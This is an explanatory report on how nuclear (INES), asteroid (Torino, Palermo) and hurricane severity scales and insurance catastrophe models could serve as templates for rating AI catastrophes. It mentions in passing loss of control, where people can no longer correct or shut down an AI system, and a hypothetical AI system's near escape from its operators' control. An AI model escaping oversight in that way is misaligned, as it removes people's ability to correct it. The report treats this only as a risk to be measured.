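# Nuclear, asteroid and hurricane severity scales as templates for measuring AI catastrophe

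## Severity scales and the loss axis of a catastrophe model

A severity scale sorts events into ordered classes, from minor to disastrous, so that the public and officials can quickly tell how bad an event is. Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), astronomers use the Torino and Palermo scales for asteroids, and meteorologists use the Saffir–Simpson scale for hurricanes. This report calls each class a *tier*, though the classes are called levels or categories in particular scales. A tier's *anchor* is the number or description that an event must meet to be placed in it. Researchers and regulators have begun to write similar scales for harm from artificial intelligence.

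Insurers use catastrophe models, which are simulations that turn a set of possible events and their frequencies into a distribution of monetary losses. Doing the same for AI is difficult because many of the harms that people fear most from it have no agreed price. One possible solution is to keep the frequencies but replace the dollar amounts with severity tiers. Whether this works depends on how a catastrophe model uses those amounts.

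### From storms to a loss curve

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) divides a catastrophe model into four modules: exposure, hazard, vulnerability and finance. Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future* counts the event set as a fifth component.

1. The modeller builds the event set, a library of simulated storms, each with a track, a wind speed and an expected frequency per year.
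2. The hazard module works out how hard each storm blows at the site of each insured building.
3. The vulnerability module converts that wind into a damage ratio, using curves that engineers have derived from studies and past experience.
4. The financial module turns damage into money, applies deductibles and limits, and adds up the result for each storm.

The output is an event loss table with one row per event. For event *i*, *λᵢ* is the number of times a year the modeller expects it to happen, and *Lᵢ* is the loss if it does. Four quantities follow.

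- Exceedance frequency, the expected number of events a year at or above a loss *x*: N(x) = Σ λᵢ, summed over the events with Lᵢ ≥ x.
- Exceedance probability, the chance of at least one such event in a year: P(x) = 1 − e^(−N(x)).
- Return period: 1 / P(x).
- Average annual loss: Σ λᵢLᵢ, summed over all events.

The formula for the probability assumes that events arrive independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process). *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes this as the usual assumption in practice. For rare events, the frequency and the probability are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which one an analyst uses. A frequency of 0.01 a year, for example, gives a probability of 0.00995. Plotting either one against *x* gives an exceedance curve.

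*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an introduction for actuaries, gives a small example with invented losses, which we treat as dollars. The example assumes at most one hurricane a year, so the annual frequency and probability of a hurricane are equal.

| Event | Frequency per year | Loss | Exceedance frequency | Return period (years) | Frequency × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
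| Category 5 | 0.003 | $15 million | 0.003 | 333 | $45,000 |
| Category 4 | 0.006 | $8 million | 0.009 | 111 | $48,000 |
| Category 3 | 0.011 | $5 million | 0.020 | 50 | $55,000 |
| Category 2 | 0.030 | $3 million | 0.050 | 20 | $90,000 |
| Category 1 | 0.040 | $1 million | 0.090 | 11 | $40,000 |

(The paper's own exceedance column differs slightly, with 0.0873 in the last row. It multiplies the chances of no storm as if the categories were independent, which sits badly with the limit of one storm a year.)

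A loss of $5 million or more has a frequency of 0.003 + 0.006 + 0.011 = 0.020, or once in 50 years. The last column adds up to an average annual loss of $278,000, which is roughly what an insurer would have to collect each year to break even over the long run. Category 2 storms account for $90,000 of it, twice as much as Category 5 storms, because they are ten times as frequent and each costs a fifth as much. Without the loss column, the exceedance frequencies would be the same, but nobody could calculate the average annual loss or how much each category contributes to it.

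The same measures can be calculated for real portfolios. Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* puts the 100-year loss for the world's insurers, the total that a year has a 1 percent chance of exceeding, at $477 billion and the 250-year loss at $606 billion.

Return periods are easy to misread. A 100-year loss has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any one year, for one region and one kind of disaster. Lloyd's Market Association compares it to rolling a hundred on a hundred-sided die. By that comparison, an insurer covering ten combinations of region and peril rolls ten dice a year and should expect a "100-year" loss about once a decade.

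The curve also has two versions. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the *largest* event in a year exceeds *x*, while the aggregate curve gives the chance that the year's *total* does. Homer and Li illustrate this with four simulated years: one loss of 100 in the first, none in the second, losses of 500 and 300 in the third, and one loss of 100 in the fourth. The third year enters the occurrence curve as 500 and the aggregate curve as 800. The difference will matter once tiers replace money, because finding the largest event requires only a ranking, while finding the total requires quantities that can be added.

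Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* warns that an insurer merging two models can add the average annual losses from different perils but not the loss curves. In a worked example from Lloyd's Market Association, a set of Californian earthquakes has a 100-year loss of about 11,000 and a set of US hurricanes one of about 12,500, yet the combined 100-year loss is only about 13,500. An analyst can, however, add the frequencies at a fixed severity, as long as the two sets share no events. In the example, hurricane losses of 13,500 or more occur at a rate of 0.60 percent a year and earthquake losses of that size at 0.40 percent, so the combined rate is about 1 percent. This method doesn't require severity to be measured in dollars.

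### Harms without an agreed price

The loss axis uses money because money makes unlike things comparable. The same guide points out that it lets an insurer compare an industrial plant in the United States with a warehouse in Belgium. Both are buildings, though, and an insured building has a stated value.

Insurers count what their policies pay, so they mostly avoid pricing harms that are harder to value. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program request for insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. The estimate covers property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation, the last limited to medical expenses, so a resident who dies at home adds nothing to the total. This is a sensible way to test whether insurers can pay their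 claims, but it does not measure the attack's severity well.

The meaning of "catastrophic" shifts accordingly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, uses the insurance industry's threshold of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, but notes that many people in AI policy use the word for harm to whole societies. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the market for such cover, estimates the economic loss from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion in direct damage. Its wider estimate, possibly trillions, covers the economic losses from withdrawn insurance, slower adoption and fleeing investors.

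Deaths are the nearest thing to an exception, because governments do price them. Economists estimate what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or what extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it, and scale that up to one "statistical" life. But this value is not settled. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, on the grounds that its past valuations were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency's administrator told critics that it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Officials can evidently count deaths without pricing them, and a scale anchored to death tolls would do the same.

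The method is even harder to justify for mass death. At an illustrative $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion and 100 million deaths to $1,000 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. But the value placed on a life is based on how people weigh small risks in a society they expect to continue, and it is hard to see why it should hold when that expectation fails.

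Political harm and loss of human control are even harder to express in dollars. Writers on AI risk use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. A stolen election has no repair cost, and no market shows what people would pay to keep the ability to overrule AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to capture in clear estimates, even qualitative ones, and that loss of control has no relevant historical record. These are problems with measurement in general, so they affect severity tiers as well as dollar estimates. Assigning a tier is less demanding, though, because an analyst only has to decide which description an event meets.

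According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates in several forms, including a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. Dollar-based models of AI risk are feasible where the harm is financial, as with much cybercrime.

An event that nobody has imagined will be missing from a catastrophe model's event set, whether the model measures severity by loss or by tier. Carpenter and colleagues start from the insurers' usual formula, in which total loss is the sum of a random number of events of random size. They point out that nobody can specify the sizes without some idea of what could go wrong, and they argue that the relevant events for advanced AI cannot all be listed. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios and that underwriters then estimate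 a probability and a loss for each. A team could ask the underwriters for a tier instead of a loss, but the underwriters would still be working from the same scenarios.

### What kind of number a tier is

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual terms for describing what can be done with the numbers on a scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) responded to a British committee's failure, after seven years, to agree on whether sensation can be measured. Stevens proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by rule, and that different rules produce four types of scale. By his test, a statistic suits a scale if it still holds after any renumbering that preserves the scale's structure.

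| Scale type | What the measurer can establish | Relabelling that leaves the scale intact | Statistics that become available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Number of cases, most common class | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
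| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation | Length, weight, counts |

Each type of scale also permits everything in the rows above it. Dollars and deaths are both ratio scales. For example, $10 million is twice $5 million, and the ratio is the same in euros. Tiers that only rank severity form an ordinal scale, on which the step from 1 to 2 may be far smaller than the step from 2 to 3.

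Suppose that a three-tier scale labels its tiers 1, 2 and 3. In one year, country A has three events in tier 2, while country B has two in tier 1 and one in tier 3. The average severity is 2 for A and about 1.7 for B, so A seems to have had the worse year. Relabeling the tiers 1, 10 and 100 preserves their order, so the scale is still just as good an ordinal scale. But A's average is now 10 and B's is 34, so B seems to have had the worse year.

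Under both sets of labels, A has a worse median event and more events in tier 2 or above, three against one. The average number of such events per year over a long period is an exceedance frequency.

Stevens was less strict than his followers. He conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results" and saw no good purpose in outlawing it, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. Others rejected the scheme as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its modern users, including designers of statistical software, ignore criticisms made since the typology first appeared, along with decades of later work on data analysis.

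Severity scales give that objection some force, because many of them don't fit into one type. A *semi-quantitative* scale has ordered tiers, some or all of them with measured limits. If tier 1 means 1 to 9 deaths, tier 2 means 10 to 99 and tier 3 means 100 to 999, the tiers can be labelled 1, 10 and 100. These labels are not arbitrary, because each is the lowest death toll in its tier, and their average across events is a lower bound on the average death toll. The arithmetic that is valid on a scale therefore depends on its anchors, so an analyst has to check those first. The general limits on averaging and adding tiers are severe and need separate treatment.

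### Intensity, consequence and threat

A severity number may measure the physical *intensity* of an event, its *consequences* for people and property, or the *threat* from an event that has not happened. Events can easily rank differently on these three measures. Lloyd's Market Association notes, for example, that a Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cost far less than a Category 3 that moves onshore.

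The historical tables in *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* show that hurricanes can rank very differently by intensity and by the losses they cause. The most intense hurricane to strike the US mainland between 1851 and 2010, measured by air pressure at landfall, hit the Florida Keys in 1935. It ranks eighth by deaths, with 408, and is not among the thirty costliest storms since 1900, even after adjustment for inflation, population and wealth. The Galveston hurricane of 1900 killed at least 8,000 people, more than any other on the list, but ranks fourteenth by pressure.

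The nuclear scale mainly measures consequences, though it also covers safeguard failures that harmed nobody. The two asteroid scales measure threat by combining the probability of a future impact with its energy. The hurricane scale measures intensity by sustained wind speed.

Where a scale could fit in a catastrophe model depends on whether it measures intensity, consequence or threat. Intensity belongs in the hazard module, and the model must still calculate the event's effects on people and buildings. Consequence belongs on the loss axis. A threat rating does not belong there because it already includes a probability, so plotting frequency against it would count the probability twice.

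For a scale of consequences with tiers 1 to K, let *f*ₖ be the expected number of events a year in tier *k*. The exceedance frequency of each tier is the sum of the frequencies for that tier and all higher ones, F(k) = fₖ + fₖ₊₁ + … + f_K. An analyst can plot it as an insurer plots N(x), with tiers on the horizontal axis instead of money. Can a curve over tiers serve the same purposes as a curve over dollars?

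## How the nuclear event scale rates an accident

Governments have rated nuclear accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes civil nuclear power and issues guidance on its safety, developed the scale with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. IAEA's *INES* (2009), a user's manual of about 200 pages, sets out the rules. The country where an event happens decides whether to rate it, and a national officer posts the result.

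Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". An event with no safety significance is Level 0.

### The three criteria

The rater scores an event on three criteria and keeps the highest score. The criteria are:

- harm to people and the environment
- damage to the barriers and controls that keep radioactive material inside a major facility
- loss of *defence in depth*, the layers of safeguards that should stop a fault from becoming an accident

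Taking the highest score is valid even on an ordinal scale, because it only requires ranking the scores. But it discards information, since an event that scores 5 for both harm and barriers gets the same rating as one that scores 5 for barriers and 0 for harm.

The table gives some of the main anchors for the first two criteria. The sievert (Sv) measures radiation dose by its effect on the body, and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert.

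| Level | Name | Release to the air (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | Harm to individuals | Damage inside a major facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 | – | – |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | More than 30 deaths from acute radiation | – |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | 4 to 30 such deaths | More than a few percent of a reactor's fuel melts |
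| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | 1 to 3 such deaths | More than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel |
| 3 | Serious incident | – | A non-fatal radiation injury, such as a burn | More than 1 Sv an hour in a working area |
| 2 | Incident | – | A dose above 10 mSv to a member of the public | More than 50 mSv an hour in a working area |
| 1 | Anomaly | – | A dose above the legal limit to a member of the public | – |

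A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays a second. Some isotopes do far more harm than others, so the rater first converts everything that escaped into the amount of iodine-131 that would deliver the same dose. To do this, the rater multiplies the activity of caesium-137 by 40, strontium-90 by 20 and plutonium-239 by 10,000, and ignores noble gases.

The manual works through several examples based on real accidents, which are slightly altered and unnamed but easy to recognise. The fire at the Windscale reactor in England in 1957 released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. Each TBq of caesium-137 counts as 40 TBq of iodine-131, so the release was equivalent to 1,300 to 2,300 TBq of iodine-131, which makes the accident Level 5. Chernobyl released 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 TBq of caesium and 10,000 TBq of strontium-90. That is equivalent to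 5.4 million TBq of iodine-131, which makes it Level 7.

The top four levels use the size of the release because a good evacuation lowers the doses people receive without making the accident any smaller. In one example, police clear everyone within 2 kilometres of a damaged power station, and nobody receives more than 1 mSv. The accident would be Level 0 based on doses alone, but the release, equivalent to 42 TBq, makes it Level 4. The rule is sensible, but it makes the upper levels of INES closer to a measure of intensity than of consequence, because a release that blows out to sea gets the same rating as an equal one that blows over a city.

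Deaths count toward the rating only if acute radiation caused them. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and four people died. Those deaths made the accident Level 5, whereas a single death would have made it Level 4.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, more than a tenth of a reactor's fuel melted, but the containment held. Studies put the highest possible dose outside the site at 0.8 mSv. The accident scores almost nothing for harm but 5 for barriers, so it too is Level 5. Plotting Level 5 as a single point on a severity axis therefore treats a contained meltdown, a fire with a large release and a scrapyard accident with four deaths as equally severe.

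### Near misses stop at Level 3

Most events that operators report are failures of equipment or procedure that harmed nobody. Raters would put all of these at Level 0 if they looked only at harm, so the scale also has a defence-in-depth criterion to separate trivial faults from narrow escapes.

At a running reactor, the rater considers whether the event required the safety systems to operate, how badly those systems had degraded, and how often an event that needs them is likely to occur. At most other facilities, the rater asks how bad the accident would have been if every safeguard had failed and counts the independent layers that were still working. The rater can then raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, or if the event exposed poor procedures or safety culture.

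An event cannot be rated above Level 3 on this criterion, however bad the result. The IAEA manual explains that such events only increase the likelihood of an accident. The cap is lower for small medical and industrial sources, which could never cause a major accident.

In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) object that the cap on ratings for near misses hides the most important ones. They consider an event that had a 10 percent chance of becoming a Level 7 accident. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, a Level 7 accident has a severity of 10⁷ in arbitrary units, and a 10 percent chance of one has an expected severity of 0.1 × 10⁷ = 10⁶. That corresponds to Level 6, but the event is rated Level 3 at most, while an accident that causes one death from radiation is rated Level 4. An AI scale with the same cap would rate a system's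 near escape from its operators' control below an accident that killed one person.

Their example of a real escape is Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor site about 10 kilometres from the plant that melted down in 2011. The same tsunami flooded Daini, but one external power line survived, so the operators could still read their instruments, and they managed to avoid an accident.

Raising the cap would be the wrong remedy for a catastrophe model, though, because a near-miss rating already contains a probability and so has the same double-counting problem as a threat rating. Wheatley and Kröger's team suggest using near misses to estimate how often accidents happen and costs to estimate how bad they are. That requires knowing which ratings came from near misses. No rating at Level 4 or above did, but a Level 2 or 3 could have come from any of the three criteria. A description of the event is public,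 but the form on which the national officer records the reason for the rating is not.

### Rating Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The meltdowns rate a 5 for barriers and controls. In April, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated that the equivalent of 630,000 TBq had escaped into the air, more than twelve times the threshold for Level 7. The rating for defence in depth could be no higher than 3, so the final rating of 7 is due entirely to the release.

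The official level rose several times, from 4 to 7, according to *Appendix*, geophysicist David Smythe's (2011) supplement to his paper on nuclear accident scales. The rules make such increases likely. The manual recommends a prompt provisional rating, which will normally reflect what has happened so far and not what might happen next. A reactor that has lost its cooling is rated at most Level 3 until its fuel is damaged, and it reaches the top levels only once radioactive material gets out. An INES rating can therefore lag behind a worsening accident.

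The rating also leaves out most of the harm that people suffered at the time. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) cites at least 573 immediate deaths from the evacuation. None of these deaths counts toward the INES rating, because radiation did not cause them. A catastrophe model that measured severity in deaths would have to include them.

Estimates of Fukushima's release grew during 2011. A Japanese regulator estimated 770,000 TBq in June, and a research team led by Andreas Stohl estimated 1,592,000 TBq in October. Neither estimate could raise the rating, because Level 7 has no upper limit. Chernobyl's release was three to nine times as large as Fukushima's, depending on the estimate, and 108 times the Level 7 threshold. If the scale continued upwards in tenfold steps, Fukushima would be Level 8 and Chernobyl would just reach Level 9.

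An open-ended top tier matters in a catastrophe model because the few largest events can dominate the total loss. In the data Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected for their 2016 paper, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of the total cost of the 216 events. INES puts both in its top tier, which has no upper limit.

### Is each level ten times worse?

The IAEA's public web page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes each level as about ten times as severe as the one below. Releases at Levels 4 to 7 fit this description because the boundaries between those levels are set at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq. Deaths fit it less closely, since Level 4 starts at one death, Level 5 at four and Level 6 at 31.

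Dollar costs fit the claim badly. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1946 to 2014, each of which had caused at least one death or $50,000 of property damage. They added up property losses, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, and counted each death as $6 million. INES levels existed for 72 of the events. The best-fitting line through those was:

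log₁₀(cost in $ millions) = 0.64 + 0.43 × level

Each additional level therefore multiplies the cost by 10^0.43, or about 2.7. Costs vary widely around the line, and those of Level 3 and Level 4 events are statistically indistinguishable.

The line predicts a cost of about $4.5 billion for a Level 7 accident, but Fukushima cost about $166 billion. Solving the equation for the level that matches Fukushima's cost gives (log₁₀ 166,000 − 0.64) / 0.43, or about 10.6. This calculation is in effect the origin of the often-repeated claim that Fukushima should have been a 10 or 11 on a seven-point scale.

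That number may be too high. Fukushima cost 37 times what the line predicts for Level 7. If cost rose tenfold with each level, that excess would be worth about one and a half levels, which would put Fukushima between 8 and 9. The other two levels come from the shallow slope of the line, which may be too shallow, for two reasons. The database includes only events that killed someone or cost at least $50,000, so it omits the many low-level events that cost almost nothing and makes low levels look more expensive than they are. It also counts lost output, and a reactor can stand idle for months after a fault that posed little danger. As the paper acknowledges, INES does not measure financial cost.

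Wheatley and Kröger reach a similar view in their later paper, using a larger database. They describe many events that were minor for safety but very expensive, especially where operators had mismanaged or concealed them, and near misses that were grave for safety but cost very little. The slope also affects their argument about near misses. With a factor of 2.7 per level instead of 10, a 10 percent chance of a Level 7 accident is equivalent to about Level 4.7 rather than Level 6, though that is still well above the cap.

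### What the dollar figures can and cannot do

The 2015 study also resembles a catastrophe model, but it uses past accidents instead of simulated ones. It shows what we can learn about rare disasters by measuring losses in dollars. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that each operating reactor has 0.002 to 0.003 events a year that cost $20 million or more, or about one event a year worldwide for the 388 reactors then running. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly level.

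For events since 1980, they found that the chance of a cost of at least *x* million dollars, given that an event costs at least 20 million, is close to (20/*x*)^0.55. At the higher rate of 0.003, the exceedance frequency is then:

N(x) = 388 × 0.003 × (20/x)^0.55

For an accident as costly as Fukushima, this works out to about once in 120 years. The first paper favors a version with an even heavier tail above $1.1 billion, which shortens the return period to 75 years and gives a 50 percent chance of such a loss within 50 years. The same researchers' 2016 paper puts the time needed for a 50 percent chance at 60 to 150 years. The first paper calls the uncertainty in its estimates "tremendous", and neither paper accounts for reforms made after Fukushima.

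The average annual loss is harder to estimate. With an exponent below 1, the formula implies an infinite average, because larger accidents don't become rare quickly enough to offset their higher cost. Calculating a finite average therefore requires assuming a maximum loss. If nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, the average is about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident costs ten times as much as Fukushima, it is about $5.5 billion. Measuring accidents in dollars rather than only in tiers makes this calculation possible, but the result depends on a guess about the worst case.

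The dollar figures for past accidents are also unsettled. The 2015 paper describes $54 billion as almost double the damage from Chernobyl, which puts Chernobyl at around $30 billion, and it attributes nearly 60 percent of all damage to Fukushima. The 84 percent share given for the two accidents a year later is possible only if the estimate for Chernobyl had risen several times over. Chernobyl's INES level has stayed at 7. The scale is too coarse to reflect the revision, so an analyst can place Chernobyl on it without settling its cost.

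### A scale with no top level

Smythe's remedy for the open-ended top tier was to replace the levels with a continuous number. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, proposed the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS), which imitates the magnitude scale for earthquakes:

M = log₁₀(20R)

Here *R* is the release into the air beyond the site, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 aligns the result with INES, so that 500 TBq, the top of Level 4, gives log₁₀ 10,000 = 4.0. Each additional unit means ten times the release, and there is no maximum. Smythe gives Chernobyl a magnitude of 8.0. Fukushima gets 7.2 using the June estimate of its release, or 7.5 using the October estimate.

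Smythe's main complaint about INES is that it mixes two things that seismologists keep apart. An earthquake has one magnitude, which describes its size at the source, and many intensities, which describe its effects at particular places. INES combines the size of a release and the doses people received into one number. Smythe would use NAMS for magnitude and rewrite the upper levels of INES as a scale of local effects.

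The formula is only as good as the estimates of *R*. The table compares Smythe's figures with those in the IAEA manual's worked examples.

| Accident | INES level | Release in the manual (TBq) | M from that release | Smythe's release (TBq) | Smythe's M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | 5 | 1,300 to 2,300 | 4.4 to 4.7 | 1,786 | 4.6 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | 20,500 | 5.6 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 |
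| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | Far below Level 4 | Below 3 | 3,700,000 | 7.9 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 5,400,000 | 8.0 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | – | – | 1,592,000 | 7.5 |

The figures agree for Windscale and Chernobyl but differ greatly for the other two. Kyshtym was an explosion in a Soviet tank of radioactive waste, and Smythe acknowledges that estimates of its release vary widely. For Three Mile Island he uses ten times the official figure, arguing that the authorities underreported the release. He then enters the total into the formula without converting it to its iodine equivalent. The manual gives noble gases no weight, so if they made up most of the release, the true magnitude would be far lower.

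Smythe's most striking result depends on Kyshtym and Three Mile Island. He finds that Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym stand apart from all other accidents, with nothing between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3, and concludes that the world should expect a catastrophic accident every 12 to 15 years. INES has two Level 7 accidents in 60 years, or one every 30. He calculates that to close the gap, Kyshtym would have to come down by 1.6, Fukushima by 1.2 and Three Mile Island by 1.0, which he considers highly unlikely. The manual's figures lower Kyshtym by 1.7 and Three Mile Island by about 5. That leaves only Chernobyl and Fukushima at the top, so both scales give one such accident every 30 years.

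In their 2015 paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used Smythe's magnitudes as evidence that the largest accidents form a separate class of runaway disasters, which they call "dragon kings". That evidence has the same weakness. Their separate test on costs was only suggestive, with *p*-values of around 0.1.

NAMS also fails to measure the harm from accidents that release little into the air. In 1999 a nuclear chain reaction started in a mixing tank at Tokaimura, Japan, and continued for about 20 hours. It exposed the immediate surroundings to direct radiation, but little material escaped. The accident is Level 4 on INES, and Smythe puts its NAMS magnitude at about 1.6. Basing a scale on a single measured quantity makes averages and ratios meaningful, but only for the kind of harm that the quantity tracks.

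### A tool for communication

Critics also complain that INES ratings are subjective, that too few of them are available, and that the scale serves public relations. The country that rates an event often has a nuclear industry to protect. In the 2015 database, 74 percent of events in Western Europe had an INES level, compared with only 26 percent in Asia and 20 percent in North America. The IAEA's public website lists only events from the past 12 months. Wheatley and colleagues add that French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety, and that few if any of these appear in the INES listings.

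Smythe points out that the manual describes INES as part of a communications strategy, and that its advice on informing the public never mentions the quantity released. He also calls the IAEA a trade association for the nuclear industry. That is an exaggeration, because the IAEA's members are governments, but its statute does commit it to promoting nuclear power.

*The INES Scale*, published by the IAEA, describes INES as a voluntary tool for telling the public how significant an event is for safety. The IAEA does not claim that it is a scientific instrument. The agency advises against using it to compare countries or operators, or to decide on an emergency response, which depends on things that INES leaves out, such as the weather and the number of people nearby. It also advises against applying the latest rules to old events. The manual explains that comparisons mislead because countries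 report minor events differently, the line between Level 0 and Level 1 is hard to draw consistently, and events at Level 2 and above are too few for meaningful statistics.

INES is a tool for quick public statements and does not have to produce good statistics, which answers much of the criticism. The criticism of the top level still holds, because giving Chernobyl and Fukushima the same rating suggests to the public that they were equally severe. INES is also a poor basis for an exceedance curve, because building one means counting events by level across countries and decades, which is close to what the IAEA advises against.

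Outsiders can rate some events too. In the 2018 paper, Wheatley and colleagues assembled about 900 events and used the manual to rate those that had no official level. They consider the collection reasonably complete from Level 2 upwards. Even so, North America accounts for 55 percent of the power-plant events they judged relevant to reactor safety but only 29 percent of the world's reactor operating experience. Northern and Western Europe account for 23 percent of the events and 37 percent of the experience. At face value, North American reactors have about three times as many such events per year of operation as reactors in Northern and Western Europe. But the US regulator publishes tens of thousands of event reports going back to 1980, and few other countries are as open, so an unknown part of the gap is due to reporting.

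## How the Torino and Palermo scales rate an asteroid threat

Astronomers rate possible asteroid collisions that are years away and will almost certainly never happen, whereas a nuclear rating describes an accident that has already happened. They use the Torino scale to give the public a whole number from 0 to 10, and the Palermo scale to give specialists a decimal number that is usually negative. Both scales combine the probability of an impact with the energy it would release.

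### A chart of probability and energy

The astronomer Richard Binzel proposed the Torino scale at the United Nations in 1995. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin (Torino in Italian), according to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*. The scale is a chart with the probability of a collision on one axis and its energy, in megatons of TNT (MT), on the other. The chart has numbered and coloured regions, and an asteroid's rating is the number of the region it falls in.

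The table condenses the official descriptions published by CNEOS, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies.

| Level | Zone | Chance of a collision | Damage if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter | – |
| 1 | Green | Extremely unlikely | – |
| 2 | Yellow | Very unlikely | – |
| 3 | Yellow | 1% or more | Local |
| 4 | Yellow | 1% or more | Regional |
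| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain | Regional |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain | Global |
| 7 | Orange | Uncertain, from a very close encounter | Global |
| 8 | Red | Certain | Local |
| 9 | Red | Certain | Regional |
| 10 | Red | Certain | Global |

A threat can have a lower Torino level than another even if its possible outcome is worse and its expected damage is greater. An asteroid that is certain to hit with 10 MT of energy is Level 8. One with a 50 percent chance of hitting with a million MT, enough for a global catastrophe, can be no higher than Level 7, because the top three levels are only for collisions that are certain. Its *expected energy*, the probability multiplied by the energy, is 500,000 MT, which is 50,000 times that of the first asteroid.

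The time left before the collision does not affect the Torino level either. It appears only in the level descriptions, under which a Level 3 or 4 threat merits attention from the public and officials if it is less than a decade away.

According to Binzel in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, astronomers revised the wording in 2005 because warnings about very unlikely impacts had frightened the public, which was the opposite of their purpose. The descriptions of Levels 1 to 4 now state that new observations will probably bring the object down to Level 0. The *Newsletter February 2025* of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, the European Space Agency's office for near-Earth objects, counts about 60 objects that had reached Level 1 since 1999, one that had reached Level 2, and one, the asteroid Apophis, that had reached Level 4. All of them later dropped to Level 0.

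### Probability against the background rate

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, accepted that the Torino scale suited the public but found it too crude for specialists who sort through large numbers of possible impacts. An impact in 90 days gets the same level as one in 90 years. A small difference near a boundary can change a threat's level, and very different threats can share one. Any object with an impact energy below 1 MT is Level 0, even if it is certain to hit.

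They proposed the Palermo scale, which compares the threat from one asteroid with the ordinary risk from all the others:

Palermo value = log₁₀ R, where R = p / (f × T) and f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here *p* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until then, and *E* is its energy in MT. The *background rate*, *f*, is the long-term average number of impacts a year with at least that much energy. Multiplying *f* by *T* gives roughly the chance that some other asteroid at least as powerful will hit first. At a Palermo value of 0, the predicted impact is as likely as this background chance. At −2 it is a hundredth as likely, and at +2 it is a hundred times as likely.

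The time until a possible impact can greatly affect its Palermo value. Moving an impact from 90 years away to 90 days away, with the same probability and energy, raises the value by about 2.6. Chesley and colleagues also consider Eros, a large asteroid with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 MT, far more than that of any other object they list, but its Palermo value is only −3.9. The value is low because the background chance of an impact at least as powerful over a million years is about 0.8 percent, roughly 8,000 times the chance that Eros will hit.

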